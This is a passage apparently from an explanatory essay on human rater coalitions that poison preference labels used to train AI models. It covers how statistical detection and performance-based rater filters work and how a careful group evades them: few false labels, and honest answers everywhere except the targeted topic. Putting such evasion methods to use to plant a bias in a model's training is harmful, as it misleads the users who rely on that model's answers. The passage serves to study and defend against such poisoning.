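Detection works best against a coalition that lies a lot. In the example with two false labels, six of the first eight labels on B and C favoured B. If honest raters favour C a quarter of the time, the next two labels would both favour C about once in 16 tries, so the group's two false labels would attract no attention. Twenty labels in a row for C would happen by chance about once in a trillion tries. Because a few false labels may be enough to change the result of a close contest, a careful group can stay below any reasonable detection threshold, as some of the simulated attackers did in Huang and colleagues' and Min and colleagues' studies.

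A developer can also test raters on questions where it has a good idea of the answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses differences in performance between models to filter and weight labels from unvetted users. A user who often prefers the weaker model's answers may be careless. But members of the painkiller group could pass by answering honestly on everything except headaches.

Stricter filters catch more coalitions but also remove more honest people. Twenty pharmacists might all prefer C to B because B recommends a dose they consider unsafe. A developer who saw only their labels couldn't tell them from twenty people who had agreed to lie.
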